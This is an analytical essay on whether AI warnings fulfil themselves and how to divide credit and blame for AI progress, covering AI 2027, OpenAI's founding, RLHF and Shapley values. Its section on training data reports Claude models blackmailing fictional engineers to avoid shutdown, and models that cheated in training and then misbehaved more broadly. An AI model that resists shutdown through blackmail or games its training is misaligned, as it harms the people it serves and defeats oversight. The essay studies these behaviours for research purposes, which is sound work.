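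Thomas's lecture presents the Kraft result as a sign of danger, because Kraft considered every controller essential to food safety. But a result of three in 832 also fits Quiggin's view that the warnings about lifts, factory equipment and other devices were badly exaggerated. The fears about old business software were probably justified, since those systems handled dates constantly and failed in tests.

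Some of this was foreseeable. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of Y2K failures would happen during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. That implied about twice as many failures in 2000. Since 1999 passed without any reported failures of critical systems, Quiggin argues that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. By then, engineers had repaired many of the most important systems, so a quiet 1999 was a reason to stop spending but not evidence that the earlier spending had been pointless.

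Officials had little reason to stop. Someone who proposed waiting would have been blamed for any failure, while someone who spent heavily could always say that the spending had worked. People who warn about AI can likewise always say that their warnings worked, unless they say in advance what they expect to happen in places that ignore them. They can do this at least for dangers smaller than superintelligence. For example, if only some companies adopt a safeguard against one kind of misuse, people can compare how often that misuse happens at each company, as long as the others haven't quietly copied the safeguard.

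### *AI 2027* and the vice president

In a footnote to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling effect. They said they were emphatically not doing this and hoped the events in their story would not happen. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards good futures. In effect, they hoped that describing the worse of their two endings, in which the race continues, would help prevent it.

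In May 2025 the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, and Americans could then be enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

Critics took this as a sign that the scenario had backfired. They said readers saw a thriller about a race with China, whatever its writers intended. One critic pointed out that in the story Chinese AI is always misaligned and only American AI might be safe, which makes AI safety and beating China look like the same goal. If officials speed up because they have read that a race is coming, the forecast is partly self-fulfilling in Merton's sense.

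Some observers were encouraged that Vice President Vance had not ruled out a pause. They noted that Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for over a decade. In February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. His worry about falling behind is therefore weak evidence that the scenario influenced him. His openness to a pause may be slightly stronger evidence, because it was less typical of him.

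China's behaviour is another check on whether *AI 2027* helped to start a race. If it had, China should have responded as it does in the scenario, with a national push, but that push has not happened. The scenario could still have hardened American attitudes without provoking China. To find out, someone would have to compare what officials said and did before and after reading it, and most officials don't say what they have read.

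The same group faces a related problem with *AI 2040*, a plan it thinks governments will probably not carry out. A treaty becomes more likely if people think it is likely, since diplomats don't want to waste years on one that will fail. Suppose that publishing a forecast of *p* makes the true chance *f(p) = 0.02 + 0.6p*. The accurate forecast is then 5 percent. Claiming 50 percent would raise the chance to 32 percent, so exaggerating would help the plan. The group published its low odds anyway, which may have lost the plan some support, and anyone who later judges the plan by whether governments adopted it should take that into account.

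### Warnings and the founding of OpenAI

Some people who accept a warning respond in ways the person giving it never wanted. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that machines far smarter than people could destroy humanity. Elon Musk publicly recommended the book that August. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

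In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was almost certainly no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he asked about starting a "Manhattan Project for AI". In June he proposed a lab that would aim to build the first general AI and treat safety as a first-class requirement. OpenAI launched that December. The May email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

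The emails are better evidence than later recollections because they were written before anyone knew how OpenAI would turn out. They suggest that the warnings affected the founders' reasoning and not just their publicity. But Altman was writing to Musk, a rich potential backer known to fear AI, so he had a reason to choose arguments that would appeal to him. In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, had played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman posted this after ChatGPT had made the company famous, and he was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted nobody to build such systems.

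Altman's reasoning resembles that of Merton's two nations. If a dangerous technology is inevitable, building it first can look responsible, but every new builder makes the technology harder to stop. The belief that nobody can prevent AGI is thus partly self-fulfilling. It might also have been true already, because Google had bought the AI company DeepMind in early 2014 and progress in the field would have attracted money even without the warnings. Judging how much OpenAI contributed to the later race, and how much the warnings contributed to OpenAI's creation, requires dividing credit among many actors.

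Any judgment of the writers who gave the warnings should consider what they could have expected. A warning that combines "this could kill everyone" with "whoever gets there first may control the future" gives ambitious readers a motive to race. The writers understood the logic of races well and could have foreseen some of that. But staying silent would have left the field to people who had never thought about the danger, and the warnings also drew many researchers into AI safety.

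### Training AI on stories about dangerous AI

A newer way for warnings about AI to fulfil themselves is through the text used to train language models, which doesn't depend on human readers. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and post-training then makes it a helpful assistant. If most of the text about AI describes machines that deceive and seize power, a model may learn that AIs behave this way.

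Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small models from scratch that differed only in what they read about AI. They then gave the models thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of them harmful but useful to an AI that wants power or survival. They drew some of the questions from AI safety articles, including *AI 2027*. In one adapted from that scenario, the model must choose whether to design a successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. They also held out a set of questions based on textbooks, for which they wrote no matching training documents.

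| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data made the models safer, so the existing mixture of science fiction, journalism and research papers apparently does some harm. But the filter removed neutral text as well as frightening text, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the harm comes from serious warnings. Adding documents about bad AI raised the rate of harmful choices by six points on questions that closely matched the documents and had no effect on other questions. After post-training, the model trained on these documents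 made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. However, the harm lasted through post-training when the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining.

These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and picking one of two answers is very different from acting in the world. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a large model. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, now think the company's safety training covered too few situations in which a model acts on its own, so the models fell back on what they had learned about AI in pretraining. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to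 follow, along with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Headlines about Claude's blackmail attempts went further than the evidence. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, followed Anthropic's public explanation, which blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil. The researchers had written only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They showed that good stories help, but they didn't test whether removing the bad ones would stop the blackmail. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in blaming the internet, though the researchers admitted gaps in the company's own training.

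Another experiment suggests that what training text says about a behaviour can affect how models act. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in 2025 on models that had learned to cheat in training. The models went on to misbehave in other ways, as if cheating had shown that they were bad. Training on documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad eliminated the wider misbehaviour. The paper also reports that Evan Hubinger, of Anthropic, worries that the problem could get much worse once models begin to regard themselves as superhuman, because stories about superhuman AI are especially dark.

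The evidence so far gives little reason to stop publishing warnings. The measured harm from extra stories about bad AI is small, while the benefit from extra stories about good AI is large and takes fairly little to get. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, documents about good AI made up only about 1 percent of the training text, and adding them in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. AI companies can add such documents themselves, and people who write warnings can help by describing an AI that faces the same temptations and behaves well.

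## Dividing credit and blame among many actors

The usual test of whether something caused a result is the but-for test, which asks whether the result would have happened without it. The town's barrier counts as a cause of dry streets during a flood, because the streets would be under water without it. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) writes the same idea as a formula, in which an actor's impact is the value of the world with the actor minus its value without the actor. This works well for one barrier and one flood, but it breaks down when several causes are at work, as they nearly always are in AI.

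The but-for test can fail when either of two causes would have been enough. In one history of the river town, a regional authority built a dam upstream that would have kept the streets dry without the barrier. If the barrier was sound, it would also have kept them dry without the dam. By the but-for test, then, neither protected the town, although the town would have flooded with neither in place. A Minnesota court faced a similar problem in 1920, after a fire started by a railway's engine merged with another fire and burned a man's property. The railway could argue that the other fire would have done the damage anyway, but the court rejected that defence and asked whether the railway's fire had been a substantial factor in the damage.

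When every cause is necessary, the test assigns too much credit in total. The barrier saved the town $50 million, and it needed the engineers' warning, the council's vote and the builder's work. The engineers, the council and the builder can each truthfully claim the full $50 million, so someone who adds up the claims in their annual reports will think they saved the town $150 million.

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed revising the test so that something counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to bring about the result. Both fires count as causes, since each was enough when combined with the dry weather and the wind. But the test gives only a yes or a no, and dividing credit requires amounts.

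### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint result. Each actor's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken across every order in which the actors could have joined.

Suppose a law passes if the government acts and at least one of two advocacy groups, A and B, pushes for it. All three act, and the law passes. The but-for test gives the government a score of 1 and each group 0, since the law would still have passed if that group had done nothing. For the Shapley values, imagine the three joining one at a time, and credit the law to whoever makes it pass by joining.

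| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the law pass |
|---|---|
| Government, A, B | A |
| Government, B, A | B |
| A, government, B | Government |
| B, government, A | Government |
| A, B, government | Government |
| B, A, government | Government |

The government completes the law in four orders out of six, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each group gets 1/6. The general formula for actor *i* is

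*φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S + i) − v(S)]*

*n* is the number of actors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of actors that leaves out *i*. Each set has *s* members, and *v(S)* is what they would achieve by themselves. The factorial part is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. For group A, the only *S* that adds a nonzero term is the government alone, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6.

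Sempere favours this rule because the shares always add up to the whole result, actors who contribute equally get equal shares, and an actor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. The engineers, the council and the builder each get a third of the $50 million, which removes the double counting. If either of two fires would have burned the house on its own, each gets half the blame.

Dividing credit by Shapley values takes far more information than anyone has. The standard definition, given in appliedAI Institute's lecture slides *Shapley Values for XAI*, assigns a number to every possible subset of the actors. Three actors make 8 subsets, ten make 1,024, and thirty make more than a billion. Sempere suggests using a calculator or approximations from machine learning, but finding the numbers is harder than doing the arithmetic, because we can observe only what the group that actually formed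 achieved. To divide credit for the present state of AI, someone would have to guess what Google would have done in a world with neither OpenAI nor DeepMind. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) have adapted Shapley values to explain why a particular outcome occurred, but their version still relies on a causal model of the situation, and nobody has a good one for an AI race.

The shares also depend on which actors the evaluator lists. If group B splits in two and both halves keep pushing for the law, the government's share rises from 2/3 to 3/4 and A's falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although A did nothing differently. If A and B merge instead, the advocates get 1/2 of the credit, compared with 1/3 as two groups and 1/4 as three. Parliament also had to vote for the law, and adding it to the original list would cut the government's share from 2/3 to 5/12.

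Shapley values also don't determine what anyone should do next. Suppose a second law needs the same backing, B has already promised to campaign for it, and a campaign would cost A a tenth of what the law is worth. A's share of 1/6 is larger than the cost, but A should not campaign, because B's campaign is enough to pass the law. The but-for test gives the same answer. But if B has promised nothing and each group assumes that the other will campaign, neither will and the law will fail, so the groups need to tell each other their plans.

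### Following a single history step by step

An evaluator who cannot observe what would have happened otherwise can still examine how a result came about. Political scientists and historians do this through process tracing, which means looking for the evidence that a claimed cause should have left at each step. In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test by how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. The percentages below are made up for illustration and assume that the evaluator initially thought the claim 50 percent likely.

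| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Confidence after finding it | Confidence after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

A true claim must pass a hoop test. For example, a burglar must have been in town on the night of the burglary, so a suspect who was elsewhere is cleared. Being in town proves little, because thousands of other people were there too. Finding the stolen silver in the suspect's cellar would be a smoking gun, which is nearly conclusive evidence. Not finding it means little, because most burglars get rid of the silver.

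One version of the claim that work by safety-minded researchers led to ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, requires that OpenAI trained it on people's ratings of its answers, a method those researchers had worked on for years. OpenAI did, so the claim passes this hoop test. *What just happened?* (Ngo 2026), a history of the field by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, adds evidence closer to a smoking gun. Several researchers who cared about safety had worked at OpenAI on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make models more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, which would be unlikely if the two products were unrelated, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

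Process tracing shows how something happened, but not whether it could have happened another way. In the river town, it would establish that the water stopped at the dam without showing whether the barrier would have leaked.

John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed a broader method called contribution analysis around 2000 for programmes with no comparison group. The evaluator writes down the steps by which the plan was supposed to work, then collects evidence about each link between them and about rival explanations. She writes the most credible account she can, finds its weakest link, and looks for more evidence there. She can then say whether the plan probably contributed, but not what share of the credit it deserves.

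Researchers working on human ratings intended, roughly, to teach models from people's judgments, find out where that breaks down, use the lessons to build better ways of supervising AI, and so make powerful AI safer. The weak step is the one to better supervision. Paul Christiano, who led some of this work at OpenAI, hoped to have a prototype of a more advanced method around the end of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic. He also expected such methods to start working on models roughly a hundred times smaller than the ones they turned out to need. Ngo judges that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. Human ratings also led to a chatbot people liked using, which led to a flood of investment, a sequence nobody had put in a plan.

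### Ngo's case against alignment researchers

Ngo argues that alignment researchers set out to advance safety faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do) and did the opposite. He calls this "pessimization", the habit of producing the reverse of one's stated goals.

His evidence comes from three companies. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3, arguing in large part that safety research needed stronger models. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others worked out how to train such models on human ratings. Irving then moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model, Gopher, in 2020 and led work on Sparrow, a chatbot also trained on human ratings. Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, whose first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". So people who said they were working on safety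 were deeply involved in all three of the ChatGPT-like systems that companies were developing in 2022.

Ngo includes himself in this criticism. While writing, he found that he had once downvoted a post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This account is more credible because people rarely invent evidence against themselves.

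The size of the blame depends on who counts as the actor. Christiano guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One commenter on Ngo's post, who disagrees with much of it, thinks the safety community as a whole sped things up by at most two to four years. Both could be right, because Christiano's colleagues could have replaced him, but without the whole community those colleagues would be gone too. It is fair to treat the community as one actor to the extent that its members recruited each other, shared funders and vouched for each other's reasons, but doing so is unfair to those who dissented. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, though Ngo complains that he never said so in public.

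People also disagree about what to compare the community with. Another commenter objects that "pessimising" a goal should mean leaving it worse off than if one had done nothing. By that standard the charge probably fails, since without any safety researchers AI would very likely have been less safe at each level of capability. The commenter compares Ngo's claim to accusing effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible, of harming farm animals because many of them chose to work on something else. Ngo's defenders compare the community with the same people refusing to do capabilities work. This standard is more demanding and assumes they had that option.

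Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising very capable AI, applied the argument to himself. He agreed that he would have made many of Christiano's choices, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had assumed the benefits were close to zero without counting them. For example, today's AI systems mostly write out their reasoning in text that people can read, and mostly refrain from the damage they could do. Ngo answered that much of the good news was luck, and that nobody can reliably estimate what would have happened otherwise.

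That answer weakens Ngo's case. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, only that people who achieve the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. But the stated goal compared progress in safety with progress in capabilities, so showing that it failed requires measuring both. Ngo has good evidence about capabilities and much less about safety. He also complains that people accepted convenient arguments for doing prestigious work and kept quiet when colleagues made bad arguments. This complaint is stronger because emails, posts and recollections can confirm or refute it without anyone guessing what would otherwise have happened.

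### Whether human feedback made ChatGPT

Much of Ngo's case depends on one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which they would prefer. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. A simpler alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers.

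In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF had done little to speed up AI. He thought that imitation worked nearly as well and that OpenAI would have had a similar success with a model trained on good dialogues. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. A footnote he added later gives the guess of a few days, which covers his work on both RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020.

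Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, was baffled. He said that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, credited it with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, and valued that impact at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The first claim was too strong. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had also greatly improved the underlying model between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

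Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it first seemed. Habryka was counting all AI spending, which he put at $200 to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards AGI. If RLHF deserves half of Habryka's estimate, its share is four to eight weeks.

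Part of their quarrel was about the but-for test. Christiano complained that if ChatGPT is credited with $10 billion, then Google's decisions, the invention of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), Microsoft's willingness to invest and a dozen other things must be credited with similar sums, and the total will far exceed the actual investment. A commenter replied that this is normal. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, their separate impacts add up to twice the company's value.

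Christiano then noticed a better answer himself. When many independent causes push a total up or down, their variances add up, but the typical sizes of their effects do not. Suppose AI investment typically varies by $100 billion. A hundred independent causes that each move it up or down by $10 billion would produce that variation, because 100 × 10² = 100². ChatGPT could then have moved investment by $10 billion and still account for only 1 percent of the variance.

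Both sides cited comparisons between models. Ngo's favourite comes from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT trained with RLHF. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had supervised fine-tuning. If so, the result would be strong evidence against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. But OpenAI's sentence doesn't include that detail, and the main comparison in the InstructGPT paper was with GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. InstructGPT was trained first to imitate good examples and then with reinforcement learning, so the raters' preference for it over plain GPT-3 shows that the two steps together make a very large difference, but not how much the second step adds.

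Beth Barnes, a safety researcher, raised a further problem with that result, telling Ngo that the small model had probably learned to please the particular people who rated it. Ngo first said this didn't change his point much, but he conceded in the comments that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

Christiano preferred to compare two later versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used full RLHF only on the newer one, and he had seen real but modest differences between them. This comparison is cleaner, though OpenAI may also have given the two models different data. OpenAI had also used human feedback on the older model, training it to imitate answers that people had rated highly. Some researchers count that as RLHF, and under their definition the comparison is between two kinds of RLHF, so it can't show what would have happened without any.

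In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing that called itself Sydney and abused some of its users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF on it, and Habryka took Sydney's behavior as proof that the alternative to RLHF produced something nobody could sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant text online to provoke it. The view of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, is stronger evidence because he had expected RLHF to fail. According to a passage that Ngo quotes from Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, Hassabis concluded after Sparrow that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

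One commenter suggested that RLHF does little for a model's good answers and much more to prevent bad ones, which fits most of this evidence. It would also explain why Christiano, who was looking at ordinary tasks, saw a modest effect while people running a public product saw a large one. Christiano therefore probably underrated how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. But even Habryka's estimate for the whole launch is under four months. Both men were guessing in early 2023, before AI spending reached its later size, so their figures may be too low. If they are roughly right, the charge that alignment researchers greatly sped up AI depends mainly on the scaling of GPT-3 and the founding of new companies, and less on RLHF.

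### "Someone else would have done it"

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Many people in AI defend their work this way, and Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team justified its launch like this too. As an excuse, the argument needs all of these to be true:

- Somebody else would have done it.
- They would have done it so soon that the delay hardly mattered.
- They would have done it no better.
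- Their decision did not depend on yours.
- A person whose action made no difference bears no blame.

There is decent evidence that when one actor holds back, another often goes ahead. According to Amodei, who has an interest in the story, Anthropic had a working chatbot before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of speeding up the race. OpenAI still released its own. Ngo says a researcher known as Janus discovered chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning, more than a year before it became common and did not publicise it widely, but others found it anyway.

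RLHF is a less clear case. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and that the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. DeepMind's Sparrow weakens this argument a little, but Irving, who led that work, had also come from OpenAI.

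The excuse that others would have done the work anyway most often fails on timing. When a reader suggested that this made the work neutral, Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." That is true of harms as well as benefits. A commenter on Ngo's post calls it "a kind of accounting fraud" to take credit for the good effects of one's work and treat the bad ones as bound to happen anyway. Habryka recalled that people working on RLHF thought it harmless because they didn't expect it to matter much commercially. They had also told him it probably wouldn't happen without them, so they can't now say that someone else would have done it.

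Christiano argues, more carefully, that his team did the work before it mattered commercially and that companies would have caught up once it did. On this view, the early start gave safety research years but sped up products by only days. This is consistent, but it assumes that companies could have built in a few weeks what had taken his colleagues years. His colleagues had spent much of that time building infrastructure for large language models, which was ready when OpenAI wanted a chatbot.

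The excuse can be stronger if the replacement would have been worse. Several commenters told Ngo that if everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, only people who don't worry would be left. Habryka himself regarded Google and Microsoft as less careful than the AI labs. But this defends only people who acted differently from their likely replacements, so it is a much better defence for someone who held back a dangerous release than for someone who shipped it on schedule.

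Ngo focuses on whether the decisions were independent. The "someone else" in 2022 was mostly other researchers who also said they cared about safety and also told themselves that someone else would do it. Suppose three teams could build a chatbot, and you lead one of them. If each of the other two has a 60 percent chance of going ahead whatever you do, the chance that at least one does is 84 percent (1 − 0.4²), so holding back prevents the chatbot 16 percent of the time. Now suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the other two are weighing the same argument and will decide as you do. Holding back then prevents the chatbot about 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.84).

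Some of that link is ordinary influence. Colleagues copy each other, and a team that refuses makes it easier for others to refuse. Nick R.J. (2025), in *More on Inevitability*, quotes a similar argument from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin says the excuse assumes a market in which someone always fills an empty place, but a few people and businesses make much of the progress in AI, so progress would slow if one of them stopped. The rest of the link exists only because similar people reason alike, and philosophers disagree about whether that should count in a decision. Ngo thinks it should, and advises people to assume that they are choosing for many others as well.

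One of his critics turns that advice around by imagining every safety-minded person refusing at once, and concludes that the result would be worse. Many important steps also came from outside the safety community. As Christiano notes, ordinary language researchers at Google invented the transformer, and the idea of pretraining such models came from Alec Radford at OpenAI, with no connection to alignment. Rival teams that had never read an argument about alignment could have gone ahead whatever the safety researchers decided. Ngo's reply is therefore strongest for the years around 2020, when very few people were building large language models, and weakest for 2026, when several companies and two governments are involved. *On Inevitability* (Borretti, 2026) argues that superintelligence is not inevitable even now, but that claim is about what everyone could still stop together, and one engineer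 who resigns today will probably be replaced quickly.

The last premise is the weakest. If making no difference removed all blame, the owners of two merging fires would both escape blame, and so would every member of a large enough gang. The point about replacement can help someone decide where to work next, because a job that others would do equally well is a poor use of a rare skill, but it is much less useful as a defence of something already done.

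The same problem affects praise. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, says that in early 2023 his colleagues discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through a problem, and chose not to write them up. The group had trouble finding money and keeping staff, and he thinks publishing would have made it richer and better known. By the but-for test its restraint achieved little, since others soon had the same ideas. But if funders reward only what people publish, fewer people will withhold such ideas in future.

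Anyone who argues that someone else would build a system anyway can make the claim checkable by naming who would build it and by when. Colleagues can score "If we don't build this, Google will within a year" twelve months later, at least if the project was left alone. Ngo similarly asks people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on and to admit it when events disprove them.

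## Comparing a plan with the alternatives available at the time

Calling a plan a mistake implies that the people who chose it should have chosen something else. The plan's failure alone doesn't establish that, because the other options might have failed too, or done worse. A critic also needs to list the options, describe what anyone could have known about them at the time, and give a reason to think those people could have carried out the better one. Critics of AI plans often describe the failure at length without listing the alternatives.

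### Three plans and three scenarios

Suppose a funder has to choose one of three plans, X, Y and Z. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI progress will be slow over the next ten years, a 30 percent chance that it will be fast, and a 20 percent chance that it will stall. The table shows how much good each plan does in each scenario, in made-up units.

| Plan | Slow (0.5) | Fast (0.3) | Stalled (0.2) | Expected value | Largest regret |
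|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4.6 | 3 |
| Y | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Z | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 5 |

The expected value of X is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.6. Y's is slightly higher, at 4.8, so a funder who trusts her probabilities should choose Y.

Regret is the gap between what a plan yields in a scenario and what the best available plan would have yielded there. If progress is slow, X yields 6 and Y would have yielded 8, so the regret of X is 2. If progress is fast, X yields 2 and Z would have yielded 5, so its regret is 3. If progress stalls, X is the best choice and its regret is 0. The largest possible regret is therefore 3 for X and 5 for both Y and Z, so a funder who wants to minimize her largest possible regret should choose X. This rule ignores probabilities, which makes it attractive to people who think nobody can put sensible odds on the future of AI.

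Suppose progress turns out to be fast and a reviewer says the funder should have chosen Z, which would have yielded 5. Z still had the lowest expected value of the three. If the ratio between slow and stalled progress stays the same, Z becomes the best bet only when the chance of fast progress is above about 47 percent. X is best between 36 and 47 percent, and Y is best below 36 percent.

Suppose next that Z depended on a treaty that no government would have signed, so it was never available. The funder chose X, progress was fast, and X yielded 2, its worst result. That was still better than Y, her only other option, which would have yielded nothing, but most people would say that X failed.

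Removing Z also changes the regrets. With fast progress the best available result is now 2, so X has no regret and Y has a regret of 2. With slow progress X still has a regret of 2. Each plan's largest regret is therefore 2, and the rule that favoured X now favours neither. It favoured X only because the comparison included Z, which nobody could have carried out. The expected values of X and Y, however, are 4.6 and 4.8 whether or not Z is included, so a critic who argues from regret has to be especially careful about which options to list.

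### A grant to OpenAI in 2017

In real cases, someone has to work out which options were available. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder that Karnofsky then led, gave OpenAI $30 million in exchange for a seat on its board. In a retrospective accusing alignment researchers of speeding up AI more than they made it safe, Ngo counts this grant among the mistakes. That year the funder also gave $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, and almost $10 million to university groups. The funder could have split its money differently, because it was already funding all three kinds of recipient.

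It is harder to settle what the funder could have known. OpenAI's backers had pledged a billion dollars, so $30 million looked like 3 percent of the total. According to a TechCrunch report that Ngo cites, donors gave only about $133 million in the end, which made the grant more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI. Ngo presents this as a case of people who think they are adding a little to something inevitable but become one of its main supporters. But judging the decision by what was known at the time means using the 3 percent figure, unless the funder had reason to expect that most of the pledges would never arrive. Asking how much money had come in would have been an ordinary precaution for a grant of that size.

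Ngo has a better complaint about the small grant to MIRI. One of the funder's reasons in 2017 was that MIRI's kind of research had little support among AI researchers, most of whom didn't yet take the danger seriously. That was a poor reason even on the evidence available then. Ngo admits that he now does research of the kind MIRI favoured, so he has an interest in concluding that it deserved more money. A poor reason for rejecting an option also doesn't show that the option was better, and showing that would require an account of what MIRI would have done with $30 million.

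### Standards for counterfactuals

Any claim about how an option nobody chose would have turned out is a counterfactual. Political scientists depend on such claims because they often study events with few comparable cases. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (2013) explains that they routinely test a causal claim by discussing an imaginary case in which the supposed cause is absent, although it is unclear how good a test this is. People studying the AI transition have even fewer real cases to compare.

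Historians sometimes dismiss the whole exercise as a parlour game. Tetlock and Belkin (2020), the editors of a volume that first appeared in 1996, answer that nobody can draw causal conclusions from history without it, and propose criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. Three of the standards in this tradition are especially useful for judging plans:

- Change as little of the real history as possible.
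- Keep the change compatible with everything else that is known.
- Trace the steps that lead from the change to the different result.

Removing Stalin as head of the Communist Party in the 1920s would have been a small change to history, since Lenin had suggested it in writing and a few colleagues could have brought it about. A democratic Russia in 1925 would have been such a large change that almost anything could have followed from it. Small changes are also more likely to have been within the power of people at the time, so preferring them is partly a test of feasibility.

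People break the second standard when they imagine one thing changed and ignore what else was happening. In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao writes that the race to build giant models could only have started at OpenAI. Ngo objects in *What just happened?* that Hao isn't taking Moore's law seriously enough. Computing was getting steadily cheaper, so other organisations would also have become able to build models of that size. Hao's claim seems to assume that this progress would have stopped without OpenAI.

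Ngo's history contains a better counterfactual. When Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, DeepMind's leaders were paying little attention to OpenAI's early language models. The few people there who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that it would need some kind of body, at least a virtual one. According to the writer Sebastian Mallaby, Irving's arrival was the deciding factor in DeepMind's turn to language models. Suppose that Irving had stayed at OpenAI, a small change that contradicts nothing we know. DeepMind would probably have started its first large language model later than 2020. But ChatGPT's success at the end of 2022 would surely have pushed DeepMind to start one, so its delay would have been about two years at most. The whole field would have been delayed much less, since OpenAI was ahead anyway. The weakest step is the assumption that ChatGPT would have appeared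 on the same date with one competitor fewer.

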